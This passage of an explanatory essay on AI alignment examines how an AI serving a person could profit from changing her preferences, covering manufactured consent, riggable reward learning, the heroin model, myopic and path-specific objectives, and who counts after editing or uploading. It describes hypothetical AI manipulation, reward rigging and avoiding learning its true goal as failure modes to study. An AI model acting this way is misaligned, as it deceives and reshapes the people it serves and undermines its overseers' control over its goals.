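| Test | Omar's addiction | Priya's education | Sam's requested edit | Nora's unrequested edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person could steer and stop the change | Fails | Passes | Passes if gradual or reversible | Fails |
| It would have happened without the AI | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
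| It did no psychological or epistemic damage | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The person approved beforehand | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| The person approves afterward | Passes while he enjoys it | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| It respects the person's meta-preferences | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Every reachable self prefers it to inaction | Fails | Fails if any reachable self resents the course | Fails if the craving Sam has a vote | Fails |

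Most people would probably accept Priya's and Sam's changes and reject the other two. Comparing with inaction can't separate the two groups, because none of the four changes would have happened without the AI. (The natural-shifts objective is a little more lenient than the table suggests, since it could favor teaching Priya if the Priya who never took the course would have rated the results highly.) Relying on approval afterward is too permissive, because it would accept almost any change.

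A change can be tested by whether the person approved it beforehand, whether it respected their meta-preferences and whether they could steer it. These tests all give the expected results, but they depend on what the person understood and wanted before the change was complete. An AI that had to pass them could therefore benefit from influencing the person earlier.

### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran combine several tests in an approach they call Constructive Alignment. Their AI tries to improve a person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, over a *trajectory*, the full sequence of events, beliefs and preferences, but it may use only policies that stay within limits. They call these limits meta-preferences too, although the designers set them and the person may never have stated any.

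Four of the limits have formulas:

- *Inner coherence*: Σₜ γᵗDₜ ≤ ε. People have momentary urges, practical goals, commitments and abstract values, and Dₜ measures how far these recommend different actions at step t. The factor γ can give distant conflicts less weight. An app that feeds Omar's urge to bet while he is trying to save for his family would use up this allowance quickly.
- *Reflective endorsement*: D(trajectory; θ_T) ≤ ε′. Here D measures how dissatisfied the person is with the whole trajectory, judged by the preferences she has at the end. This limits plans that people will come to regret.
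- *Bounded influence*: ΣₜΔₜ ≤ B, and Δₜ ≤ δ for every t. Here Δₜ is the distance between the person's expected preferences under the AI's policy and under a baseline policy.
- *Epistemic integrity*: E[error(bₜ₊₁)] ≤ error(bₜ) for every belief b that affects her preferences. An AI may not, on average, make her factual beliefs less accurate.

The fifth, *empowerment under uncertainty*, is a principle without a formula. The less sure the AI is about what someone wants, the more it should favor plans that keep her options open.

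Epistemic integrity covers only factual errors, so it would stop an AI from misinforming Alice about burgers but not from persuading her that health hardly matters. Earlier research by Kanwal and Tran suggests that correcting factual errors can be enough to change preferences. They found that students' preferences about how to learn sometimes rest on mistaken folk theories, and that these preferences change when someone corrects the mistake.

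Nora's edit easily meets most of these limits. It reduces the conflict among her wants, leaves her with no regrets and requires no false belief. The main obstacle is bounded influence. Suppose the original Nora is at 0 on a line, the contented one is at 1, and δ is 0.1. The AI can't move her to 1, either at once or gradually. If it moved her by 0.02 a year while the baseline Nora stayed at 0, it would have to stop after five years. The formula limits how far the person can ever be from the baseline, which protects better against gradual manipulation than a limit on the speed of change, which is how Kanwal and Tran describe δ.

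The same limit applies to Priya's education, and the total allowance B restricts lasting lessons especially tightly. If the tutor permanently shifts her values by 0.05, that change uses 0.05 of the allowance every year, so an allowance of 1 is gone after 20 years. An intense fad that lasted a month might use far less.

The formula also has a gap because it compares only expected preferences. An AI that tossed a coin to decide whether to make Nora crave or shun company would leave the average unchanged. A designer could close the gap by comparing the whole range of possible outcomes, as Carroll and colleagues' constrained objective does.

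Empowerment helps too, since a permanent edit leaves Nora with fewer ways to change course. But empowerment matters most when the AI is unsure what she wants, and the AI can reduce that uncertainty by making her preferences simpler. The man who now always orders a burger and fries is easy to predict, so the AI has less reason to keep his other options open.

Kanwal and Tran leave the designers to choose the limits, the measure of distance and the baseline. They say these choices are partly moral, and that a model of changing preferences isn't enough to determine which changes are improvements. They also suggest stricter requirements for systems with more influence, so a companion someone talks to every day would need more safeguards than a tool they use once.

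### Approval the AI has arranged

Since an edit to Nora's preferences can also make her approve of the edit, the obvious remedy is to require her approval beforehand as well. That blocks edits she hasn't agreed to, but it also gives the AI a reason to get her to consent.

Suppose the AI spends a year persuading Nora that ambition has made her unhappy, and she rates that year 0.55. She then asks for the edit. She is ill during the second year but no longer angry, so she rates it 0.3, and she rates every later year 0.95. After three years, this plan ties with ordinary service at 1.80. After four, it leads by 2.75 to 2.40. An AI with a following target and a consent rule would therefore have an incentive to persuade her to want the edit, and she would agree to every step.

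A partial reply can be drawn from medicine. Kanwal and Tran point to accounts of informed consent in bioethics, which separate autonomous preferences from those produced by coercion or illness. Designers could apply this idea to Nora by requiring a waiting period and advice from somebody who gains nothing from the edit. These safeguards would make it harder for the AI to manufacture consent, but their value depends on Nora and her adviser having sources of information the AI doesn't control.

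Another response is to discount any consent that the AI has influenced. Taken literally, this would invalidate nearly all consent, because the AI has to explain the edit before Nora can agree to it. A more workable rule would allow explanation and forbid manipulation, but someone would again have to judge which influence is legitimate.

### Agreeing to worse judgment

People can also approve of changes that leave them less able to notice a mistake. A man troubled by religious doubt might ask for an edit that makes him completely certain that God exists. He would sincerely want it, and afterward he would be certain that he had chosen well. Without the technology, he would have to keep thinking, and he might eventually decide that certainty wasn't a good thing to want. Human reflection may be safe partly because people can't carry out every conclusion they reach along the way.

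The damage test might rule out this edit, since a man who can't doubt has lost something reasoning requires. The requirement that people be able to correct course would also rule it out. Kanwal and Tran's epistemic integrity criterion would help less, because it gives an answer only where reliable evidence is available, and whether the edit increases his error depends on whether God exists.

A rule that protected everyone's power to reconsider could prevent people from making useful commitments. Alice deliberately limited her later self with her rule about unhealthy food, and people make promises and sign contracts for similar reasons. One could allow commitments that restrict what a person can do but refuse edits that restrict what she can think. Alice can still regret her rule and argue against it, whereas the man has given up the ability to regret his choice. That seems a sensible place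 to draw the line, though it wouldn't settle every case, since Sam also gives up the ability to want something and few people would object to that.

### A long series of endorsed steps

Even if everyone approves of each change and keeps sound judgment, the changes can add up to a result that nobody at the start would have accepted. Suppose a society has 20 basic values, and each generation willingly replaces one of them. Every generation shares 19 of its 20 values with its parents and can explain why it gave up the other. After 20 generations, all of the original values could be gone. The first generation might have accepted four or five of the replacements and been appalled by the rest.

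Gene editing and other alterations to the brain could speed up this process, so that changes that once took centuries happen within a lifetime.

Some people would call the result progress. Many people from 1800 would dislike much about the present, but few people today think this proves the present is worse. If there were good reasons for each change, the distance from the starting point alone isn't an objection. This reply is strongest when later people can explain what earlier people got wrong. It is weaker when values changed without good reasons, because each generation's approval of its own values is then the only reason to think them better.

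One could require the starting generation to approve of every later step. That would stop values from drifting, but it would lock in the starting generation's values, as the snapshot view does. A compromise would fix a few general values permanently, such as concern for others' suffering, and leave the rest open. People would still have to agree on the list, and later generations could keep the words while changing what they meant.

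The AI might instead show people where a series of steps is likely to lead and ask them to approve of that outcome as well as the next step. This could work over a few decades. Over longer periods, people's values and the AI's actions would affect each other, and small differences might then grow until the outcome was unpredictable.

The AI's choice of which steps to offer may be the harder problem. Suppose there are ten changes people would accept at each of 20 stages. That gives up to 10²⁰ sequences, and some of them end with people who are very easy to satisfy. An AI that chose which changes to suggest, and in what order, could lead people through one of those sequences without proposing anything they rejected. Asking for approval at every step wouldn't prevent this as long as the AI gained from the final result, so some researchers have tried to design learning processes that an AI has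 no reason, or no ability, to influence.

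## Fourth view: remove the AI's reason to influence what it follows

If an AI gained nothing by changing what Nora wants, its designers wouldn't need to decide which changes are legitimate, including the hard cases that fall between Luis's farm visits and Marco's sect. The AI could follow her preferences however they changed, because no plan would score higher for changing them.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt make this case in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. A person's political beliefs are an example. Giving an AI an incentive to promote the right beliefs would require somebody to rank beliefs, and it may be unethical for a company to adopt such a ranking. The ranking is unnecessary if the AI has no incentive to influence beliefs in any direction. Such an AI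 may still change people's beliefs, as long as it never uses them as a means to a higher score.

### Two problems with the evaluator

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, separates an easy problem from a hard one, and *Stable Pointers to Value II* summarizes both. The easy problem arises when an AI predicts the reward it will receive and picks the plan with the highest prediction. Such an AI gains by taking over whatever supplies the reward. The solution is to have the AI judge every plan with its current evaluator, as the careful chess agent does when it leaves its own utility function unchanged.

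The hard problem arises when the evaluator refers to a person, as it does for Nora's AI. The AI can then change her without changing its own goal. According to *Stable Pointers to Value II*, definitions of "how much the human likes the plan" are usually open to this kind of manipulation. The designs below are attempts to find a definition that isn't.

### An AI that is unsure of its goal

One idea is to treat Nora's preferences as an unknown fact that the AI has to discover. In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey described an agent that is uncertain about its own utility function. It starts with a set of candidate functions and a rule for how evidence changes their probabilities. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, studied agents of this type. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, gives the score of an action a as

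Score(a) = Σ_w P(w | e, a) × Σ_u P(u is correct | w) × u(w)

Here e is the evidence so far, u is a candidate utility function, and w is a possible world, including what the AI will have learned in it. The AI judges each future by what it would believe about its goal in that future.

Armstrong tests the formula with an absurd case named after a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An AI thinks it equally likely that its correct goal is to bake cakes or to cause deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmer which goal is correct. If it asks, it expects to hear "cake" half the time and score 1, and "death" half the time and score 3, for an average of 2. If it doesn't ask, its best option is to cause three deaths, which it values at half of 3, or 1.5. It therefore asks, whereas an AI that judged its later actions by its current values, which are split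 between the two goals, would expect only 1 from asking and would avoid the question.

Now suppose the AI has worked out that the programmer will say "cake". If it asks, it will make one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay split evenly between cake and death, so three deaths still score 1.5. It therefore doesn't ask, even though it knows the answer. If cakes had been the easier option, it would have made an effort to get the programmer to say "cake". Armstrong calls this *motivated value selection* and lists ways a capable AI might do it, such as questioning people when they are tired, asking leading questions, or bribing and threatening them.

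Armstrong's remedy borrows from ordinary reasoning about evidence. Someone who knows that tomorrow's test will show they are ill should already believe they are ill. Likewise, no action should change the probability that the AI expects, on average, to give any candidate goal:

Expected P(u is correct) after a = P(u is correct) now

Armstrong calls this condition "conservation of expected ethics". An AI that satisfies it can learn a lot by asking but can't predict which way the answer will shift its values. For example, if it knows the programmer will say "cake", it must already value cake.

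The condition is too weak. Suppose the AI can make either three of an easy option or one of a hard one, and will learn whether cake or death is the easy option before it acts. If it doesn't ask the programmer which goal is right, it can make three of the easy option and expect to score 1.5. If it asks, and expects the programmer to name the hard option, it expects to score only 1. Cake and death remain equally likely to be the right goal, so the AI meets the condition, yet it still gains by not asking. Armstrong therefore requires the equality to hold given any fact about the world, including which option is easy. The paper doesn't construct an agent that satisfies this stronger rule, and Armstrong warns that the rule may be too strict to be useful.

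### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, turned these ideas into a general theory of AI systems that learn their goal while acting on it. A learning process is *riggable* if the AI can steer it, on average, toward one reward function rather than another. More exactly, the process is unriggable if, from any point onward, the average

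Σ_h P(h | π) × Σ_R P(R | h) × R

is the same for every policy π. Here h is a complete history of actions and observations, and R is a reward function the AI might end up with.

A stronger property is that the process is *uninfluenceable*, which means that facts about the world settle the goal and the AI's actions only help to reveal those facts. In symbols,

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

where μ is a possible environment. The AI can change how much it knows about μ, but it has no way to change which reward function goes with μ.

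In the paper's example, a child is choosing between banking and medicine and will ask one parent, then do what that parent says. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1. This rule can have any of three properties, depending on what the child believes about the parents.

| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The learning process is |
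|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin toss | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

In the last row, the child picks a career by picking a parent, and asking the mother scores 10 while asking the father scores 1. Suppose asking the mother also takes one point off the child's score, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, since 9 is more than 1. But asking the father would have scored 10 instead of 9 if the child were judged as a banker, and 1 instead of 0 if judged as a doctor. The child accepts a lower score by both standards to be judged by the more generous one. Nora's AI does something similar when it accepts a score of 0 for a year so that a more easily pleased Nora will do the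 rating.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that with an unriggable process, the AI's best policy never takes a loss that is certain under every reward function it might learn. They also prove that for any riggable process, the reward functions can be reassigned to the answers so that the best policy does take such a loss. A riggable process may work well for a while, but only because its rewards happen to be assigned in a harmless way.

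They also prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that the reverse is nearly true. For any unriggable process, one can construct an uninfluenceable process with the same expected rewards, and therefore the same best behavior, if the set of possible environments is large enough. This is only partly reassuring, because the construction can require goals that nobody intended. In the coin-toss row, it needs worlds in which the child's true goal is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

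Being unriggable is also not enough for safety. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an AI plays white or black at chess, and the AI is rewarded if its color wins. Before the toss, the AI can reverse the reward, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins instead. White and black are still equally likely to be the rewarded color, so the process is unriggable. The AI reverses the reward anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

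The researchers then trained simulated robots on a small grid, with money worth 10 points, a stethoscope worth 1, and a penalty of 0.1 for each move. In one version, both parents would say "doctor" if the robot asked. The ordinary robot learned not to ask, which kept its goal an even mixture of the two careers. It could then take the money and credit itself with 4.9 points, even though it earned −0.1 under the "doctor" reward function it had avoided learning.

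### Goals fixed by what would have happened

One method makes any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose we tell an AI to maximize the reward function that someone will write down and put in an envelope an hour from now. The AI can write the function itself, so this process is highly riggable. If we instead tell it to maximize the function that someone *would* have written had we never switched it on, it can still put a letter in the envelope, but that letter isn't evidence of what the person would have written. In the grid world, robots built this way asked when they needed to know and went straight to the right square when they already knew.

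For Nora, the corresponding goal would be what she would have asked for if there had been no AI, which is a form of the inaction baseline. The method also requires designers to settle a great deal in advance, a drawback that matters more outside the grid. They have to do this because, as Armstrong and colleagues note, a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. If the rule is "ask a parent", the designers must define "ask" and "parent" precisely.

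Examples may not be enough to define such terms. *Stable Pointers to Value II* discusses teaching a system what building a bridge means by showing it labeled cases. The intended idea fits the labels, but so does "situations that people labeled as bridge-building during this training", which fits even when the labelers make mistakes. More examples can't rule out the second idea, because people label those too. The post suggests asking people to judge invented worlds in which nobody is labeling anything, though the system would then have to explain its own concepts in terms people could understand.

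Demski also describes a case in which an AI could corrupt a hypothetical goal. Suppose the AI's goal is whatever an imagined society of thoughtful people would settle on after long reflection. Those people might well consult a powerful AI, perhaps one that reasons just as this one does. The real AI's way of making decisions would then help determine what they concluded. If it were disposed to talk them into valuing something trivial, it could give itself an easy goal in the real world without influencing any real person.

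Demski's answer is a form of indifference. When the AI compares its options, it treats the definition of its goal as given, and ignores any effect its choices would have through the imagined society. Armstrong's 2015 paper works out a version of indifference for an AI that will switch from one goal, u, to another, v. After the switch, its score is

v − E(v | the switch happens) + E(u | the switch fails)

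The E terms are expected values, and the designers add a tiny chance that the switch fails so that the last term is defined. Suppose Nora's AI helps with her novels and expects 6 points if it carries on. If she takes up gardening and the AI expects 4 points from helping with that, its new score is v − 4 + 6, which it expects to equal 6. If it expects 9 points from gardening instead, its new score is v − 9 + 6, which it also expects to equal 6, so it has no reason to hasten or prevent her change of interests.

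But the AI is also indifferent to how well it will later achieve the new goal. If it could sell 0.01 points' worth of extra novels by paving over Nora's garden, it would, because the formula compensates it in full for the points it can no longer earn from gardening. Armstrong acknowledges that the agent will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now. The paper also mentions that the agent may let the machinery for switching goals decay, and that it may build helper programs without it.

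### The heroin model

An AI can treat people's preferences as a fact it cannot change and still end up changing them. In Armstrong's post *Heroin model*, an AI can force heroin on a man or leave him alone. If it forces heroin on him, he will desperately seek more; otherwise, he will make a moderate effort to avoid it. His behavior produces almost no direct gain or loss, but the AI uses it as evidence of what he wants.

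The AI assumes that the man is rational and that his utility function was fixed before it arrived. It considers simple functions, such as "heroin is bad", and compound ones, such as "heroin is very good if the AI forces it on me and mildly bad otherwise". At first, it thinks heroin is most likely bad, so it leaves him alone. Then it learns that he would avoid heroin if left alone but strongly want it once forced to take it. Only the compound function fits a rational man who would behave in both ways. If a strong preference counts as 2 and a mild one as 1, forcing heroin on him scores 2 and leaving him alone scores 1, so the AI forces it on him.

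The AI concludes that it has discovered something that was already true of the man and acted on it. Its mistake is to assume that he is rational, since the drug overrides what he wants instead of revealing it. Further observation can't correct that mistake, because any behavior looks rational under some compound function. In this model, the AI's behavior gets worse as its predictions improve.

A commenter under the post objected that the conclusion doesn't follow. The man never chooses whether the AI forces heroin on him, so his behavior can't show how he ranks the two situations. Subtracting 1,000 from the value of every outcome in which he gets heroin doesn't change the behavior the compound function predicts, but it makes the AI leave him alone. The model therefore doesn't determine what the AI will do. The commenter proposed setting the relative value of the two situations by looking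 at what people try to bring about. If the man doesn't try to influence whether the AI drugs him, the AI should treat the two situations as equally good.

Armstrong accepted that the functions need a common scale, and said the original idea was to treat strong drug-seeking as a sign of high reward. The commenter asked why it couldn't equally be a sign of misery without the drug, which Armstrong called a good point. The commenter also doubted that heroin makes a man's preferences easier to satisfy, since an addict might demand twice as much as the AI can supply. Armstrong replied that the AI could get an addict to endorse anything by offering him another dose for saying that his true reward function is whatever the AI chooses.

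The objection refutes the claim that such an AI *will* manipulate people. But the AI's behavior is still worrying, because whether it drugs the man depends on a constant that we can't determine by observing him. This is the same scale problem that let a change of units determine what happened to Bob, and it arises here even though the AI was supposed to have no power over its own goal.

### Planning only a short way ahead

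A cruder way to stop an AI from benefiting from changed preferences is to have it ignore the period when the benefit would come. An AI that looks only one year ahead, for example, has no reason to change Nora's preferences. Carroll and colleagues include this approach among their eight objectives as the *myopic* reward, which at each step maximizes only that step's score.

Researchers had disagreed about whether short horizons prevent influence or encourage it. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by identifying three effects of changing the horizon:

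- A longer horizon brings more kinds of influence within reach. An AI that trains on stretches of five steps can't carry out a manipulation that takes six, so it can't discover that the manipulation works.
- A longer horizon gives the AI more time to recover the initial cost, as in Bob's case.
- A longer horizon brings delayed costs into view, so it can also make influence less attractive.

The clickbait case illustrates the last effect. Suppose a reader who trusts a site gives it 3 points for a clickbait story and 2 for an honest one, and a reader who has lost trust gives 1 and 0.5. One clickbait story destroys the trust. A system that plans one step ahead always picks clickbait, earning 3 points the first time and 1 each time after that. A system that plans two steps ahead starts with an honest story, because an honest story followed by clickbait earns 5 points, while clickbait twice earns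 4. If it makes a new two-step plan after each story, it keeps choosing honest ones. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

Short horizons also make an AI less useful, since much of what people want help with takes planning. Approval-directed agents, which *Stable Pointers to Value II* traces to the researcher Paul Christiano, are meant to reduce this loss. Such an agent chooses each action for the approval a person would give it, and leaves the person to consider its later effects. *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", develops a training method along these lines. The AI trains on the reward for its current step plus an overseer's approval of that step, and the overseer may take the distant future into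 account.

The paper proves that this narrows what the AI has an incentive to control. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an AI choosing an action has an incentive to control every later state and reward. Under *MONA*, it has an incentive to control only the immediate state and reward, and the approval for that step. An AI trained this way would gain nothing from spending a year persuading Nora to want an edit in order to get higher ratings in later years.

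The AI still has a reason to influence the approval itself, though. If Nora is the overseer and a single message can flatter or frighten her into approving, the AI has a reason to send it. The design is better at preventing long campaigns than one very persuasive message, and it relies on the overseer to notice if a series of acceptable steps is leading to a bad outcome.

### Cutting chosen routes out of the score

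Farquhar and colleagues don't limit how far ahead the AI can plan, but they remove particular chains of cause and effect from its reward. They use the same kind of arrow diagram that was used to explain the snapshot target. They aim to remove what *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) calls an *instrumental control incentive*, which here is a route by which the AI can affect its reward through people's preferences.

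In the real world, such routes exist and nobody can delete them. The AI can be trained, however, as if they didn't exist. The designers divide the world into delicate parts, such as Nora's preferences, and *robust* parts, such as her bank balance. They then cut two sets of arrows, those from the AI's present and later actions to her later preferences, and those from the robust parts of the world to her later preferences. The second cut matters because an AI that couldn't count on persuading Nora directly might otherwise rearrange her surroundings until she changed her mind. What is left is the *path-specific objective*:

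Score(a) = expected total reward if the AI takes action a, while people's preferences develop as they would have after a default action

Her preferences still affect the score, but the AI's effect on them doesn't. To model how her preferences would develop without the AI's influence, the designers can simulate a policy they trust, use a rule of thumb about how preferences usually change, or hold her preferences fixed as they are now.

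An example shows how this differs from a permanent snapshot. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates as though the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent includes that fact in its next calculation and takes the short way. Similarly, an AI serving Nora would have no reason to make her a gardener, but if she became one anyway, it would help with her garden.

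A comment under another post describes a case closer to a news feed. A site suggests five posts in a row, and a reader who doesn't click on one leaves. Posts about cats get a click half the time. The first post about pandas gets a click only 40% of the time, but anyone who reads it becomes so fond of pandas that they click on all the panda posts that follow. Five cat posts bring about 0.97 clicks on average, and five panda posts bring 2. An ordinary click-maximizer therefore shows panda posts, which makes some readers fond of pandas. An agent that ignores its own effect on opinion assumes that every panda post has a 40% chance of a click. It expects only about 0.66 clicks from the five panda posts, so it shows cats.

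The AI must work out what would happen if its action changed everything except people's preferences, a situation that never occurs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, beyond a single step, no experiment can measure the effect they need, so estimating it takes a simulator or extra assumptions. In Armstrong and Gorman's example of what can go wrong, from *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), a mobile game earns more if a new player buys an expensive mace instead of an equally good sword. The game can match the player against a skilled opponent who uses the mace, which leads the player to overrate the mace but also teaches them how to fight with one.

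The designers tell the AI to ignore the change in the player's opinion but to count the change in skill. In the data, the two always occur together, so a model in which the change in opinion causes the purchase fits as well as one in which the change in skill does. An AI with the opinion model has no reason to push the mace, but an AI with the skill model goes on manipulating players as before. The problem should be common with real people, because what they know, what they are used to and what they like tend to change together.

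### Influence without a motive

An AI with no reason to change people may still change them as a side effect, because it has no reason to avoid doing so. Suppose Nora's AI can promote her novels in two ways. One earns 0.60 a year and leaves her as she is. The other earns 0.61 but shows her readers' ratings every morning, until she cares more about the ratings than about writing. An AI that doesn't count its effect on her preferences chooses the second way for the extra 0.01. This still counts as an influence incentive, although the AI gains nothing from the change itself.

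Farquhar and colleagues tested their path-specific objective on a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users click more on what they like, and the simulation assumes that they grow fonder of whatever they see. Each recommender learns from individual clicks, but every ten steps the training program replaces the worst recommenders with copies of the best. This selection favors recommenders whose users have become predictable. The path-specific objective removed that advantage, and users' tastes drifted more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy.

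People's tastes still drifted, even when the recommendations were random. Accurate recommendations changed tastes faster because an accurate system repeatedly shows people the same topics. An earlier remedy, which moved each recommender to a new group of users at every step, slowed the drift at first but eventually produced more of it, because it also made the recommendations better.

The method therefore protects people only if their preferences are *stable*, by which Farquhar and colleagues mean that actions not aimed at changing them are unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box that opens when someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be stable because people already face pressure from many directions. But they also note that an AI that only tries to be interesting will radicalize a user if the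 content that user finds most interesting also happens to radicalize people with the same views. Stability seems hard to prove, and they designed their experiment so that preferences were not stable.

It is also less plausible for physical interventions than for words. A drug that an AI recommends purely to help Nora sleep might also dull her ambition, and she couldn't argue with that effect as she could with an article. An implant that restores a lost ability might alter her moods. Removing the AI's motive would keep it from deliberately searching for the one change that makes her easy to please, but it would do little about the ordinary side effects of powerful tools, which could add up over decades.

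A designer could add a penalty for changing people, but they would have to decide how much change is too much and which changes don't count. This view was meant to avoid those judgments, but it doesn't avoid them completely, because a designer still has to decide which parts of a person are "delicate", meaning the AI should have no reason to influence them. In the recommender experiment, the researchers treated users' tastes as delicate but their loyalty to the platform as something a system could fairly earn. They describe such choices as complicated ethical decisions. These choices can also remove a reason for good influence. If Priya's concern for wetlands counts as delicate, an AI tutor gets no credit for awakening it, so the chance that she might come to care gives the tutor no reason to teach her ecology better.

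The agent by the river also takes advantage of an accident it had no reason to cause. Likewise, if an AI with this design changes Nora as a side effect, it will then serve the preferences she has after the change.

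## Whether an edited, enhanced or uploaded person still counts

An AI that keeps serving Nora after accidentally changing her assumes that the changed woman is still Nora. Few people would doubt this if a sleeping pill had dulled her ambition, but people might if surgeons had replaced most of her brain with electronics, or if her body had died and a program with her memories were running in a data center.

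All four views need to settle whether a changed person still counts as the same person. An AI with a following target has to identify the being whose current preferences it should read. An AI that counts only endorsed changes has to know whose endorsement to seek, and designers who want to remove the AI's reason to influence people must first say who those people are. A snapshot needs an answer too, even though Nora as she was at launch gives all the ratings. In Hibbard's design she rates her own life in each possible future, so the AI has to pick out someone in that future and treat that person's life as hers. If Nora is uploaded in one of those futures, the AI could show her the upload's life or show her that she has died, depending on whether it counts the upload as her.

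### How either answer can reward the AI

Suppose an AI maximizes the average satisfaction of ten people. (The numbers here and in later examples are invented.) Nine of them rate their lives 0.7. The tenth, Tomas, is hard to please and rates his 0.2, so the average is 0.65.

Whether or not altered people still count, the AI gains most by altering the person it serves worst, who in this example is Tomas. If people leave the group once they have changed enough, the AI can alter Tomas until he no longer counts. The average for the remaining nine is 0.7, and nothing that happens to him afterward affects the score. If altered people stay in the group and the AI follows their new preferences, it can edit him so that he rates his life 0.95, which raises the average for all ten to 0.725.

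Excluding altered people also hurts people nobody tried to manipulate. A patient who accepted a brain implant for a tremor could lose the AI's help, and others might refuse treatment they need for fear of losing that help too.

The question is difficult partly because membership combines two roles. The AI should try to improve each member's life, and each member's present wants define what counts as an improvement. Designers could separate these roles, so that if the AI edited Tomas without his consent, he would still count in the average but his life would be rated by his earlier preferences. The AI would then have no reason to push him out of the group or make him easier to please. But an AI permanently bound by those earlier preferences might deny the edited Tomas everything he now enjoys, and it would still have to recognize which changes he had chosen.

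### What the technologies can do now

Gene editing can correct some disease-causing mutations in a living person, but nobody has used it to change what a healthy person wants. In 2025, doctors treated an infant known as KJ, who had a life-threatening metabolic disorder, with a gene editor made for him alone. According to MedNous' *First successful in vivo base editing*, this was the first success of its kind. The brain is a harder target than the liver, where KJ's treatment worked. Palmgren's *Brain-directed gene editing ends in death* (2026) reports that a six-year-old girl in China died seven days after researchers injected trillions of virus particles carrying a gene editor into her spinal fluid. The Broad Institute's *Prime editing treats childhood brain disease in mice* reports that a related method repaired mutations that cause the disease, and that treated mice lived more than twice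 as long as untreated ones.

Some brain implants only read signals. *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman) reports that Neuralink won permission in November 2026 for a US trial of an implant that turns intended movements into computer commands. Other implants deliver current to the brain, a treatment known as deep brain stimulation, and can change what people like. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a 60-year-old patient who suddenly developed a distinct preference for Johnny Cash after doctors stimulated part of the brain's reward circuit. This is a single case, and nobody chose the new preference for him.

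Evidence on wider personality changes is limited. *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* covers 32 people with Parkinson's disease, 17 of whom had brain stimulation and 15 a drug pump. Overall, patients and their relatives reported less conscientiousness and more neuroticism after treatment, though the disease itself may explain some of this. *Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders* concludes that personality changes from stimulation are not the norm and are usually mild and temporary. Philosophers have written a lot about whether patients remain themselves, but *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, a review of 77 works on the ethics of such treatments, found only two with quantitative data.

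Uploading is much further off. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete wiring map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that such a map records how many connections run between neurons but omits their exact strengths and delays, and adds that "we have not uploaded flies". The largest volume of human brain mapped in comparable detail is about one cubic millimeter, in which researchers have fully checked 104 neurons, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). Mapping also requires technicians to slice up a dead brain.

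### Five ways to decide who belongs

Three imagined cases help to compare the possible rules. In the first, Ruth receives implants over 20 years that take over the work of one brain region after another. In the second, technicians destroy her brain while scanning it and then run the copy. In the third, parents have an embryo's genes edited and the child is born a few months later.

| Rule | Gradual implant | Destructive upload | Gene-edited child |
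|---|---|---|---|
| A list of named people | In, if the AI can tell which later being is Ruth | Unclear, since the list doesn't settle whether the copy is Ruth | Out until somebody adds the child |
| Bodily continuity | In, until too little living tissue remains | Out | Needs a separate rule for births |
| Psychological continuity | In, if memory and character carry over | In, if the copy is accurate enough | Needs a separate rule for births |
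| Species or genome | In | Out | Depends on how large an edit the rule allows |
| Consent of existing members | They decide | They decide | They decide |

A list of the people whose preferences the AI serves is clear when the designers write it, and nobody can join it just by coming into existence. But the list contains only names. If Ruth is on it and a program in a data center claims to be her, the designers need another rule to decide whether it is.

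*Bodily continuity* means that a person remains the same person as long as the same living body survives. Hospitals and courts identify people in roughly this way, and bodily continuity is hard to fake. But if Ruth's implants replace a few percent of her brain each year, there is no obvious year in which she stops being Ruth. The designers could set a limit of, say, half her brain tissue, but an AI that would score higher if she no longer counted could then recommend the implant that puts her over the limit.

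*Psychological continuity* means that memories, intentions and character carry over from one time to the next. Philosophers who favor it disagree about whether the later person must resemble the original directly or need only belong to a chain in which each stage resembles the one before. If direct resemblance is necessary, one drastic edit removes Tomas from the group whose preferences the AI serves. If a chain is enough, the AI has an incentive to change him in small steps, because it can then keep him in the group and make him as easy to please as it likes.

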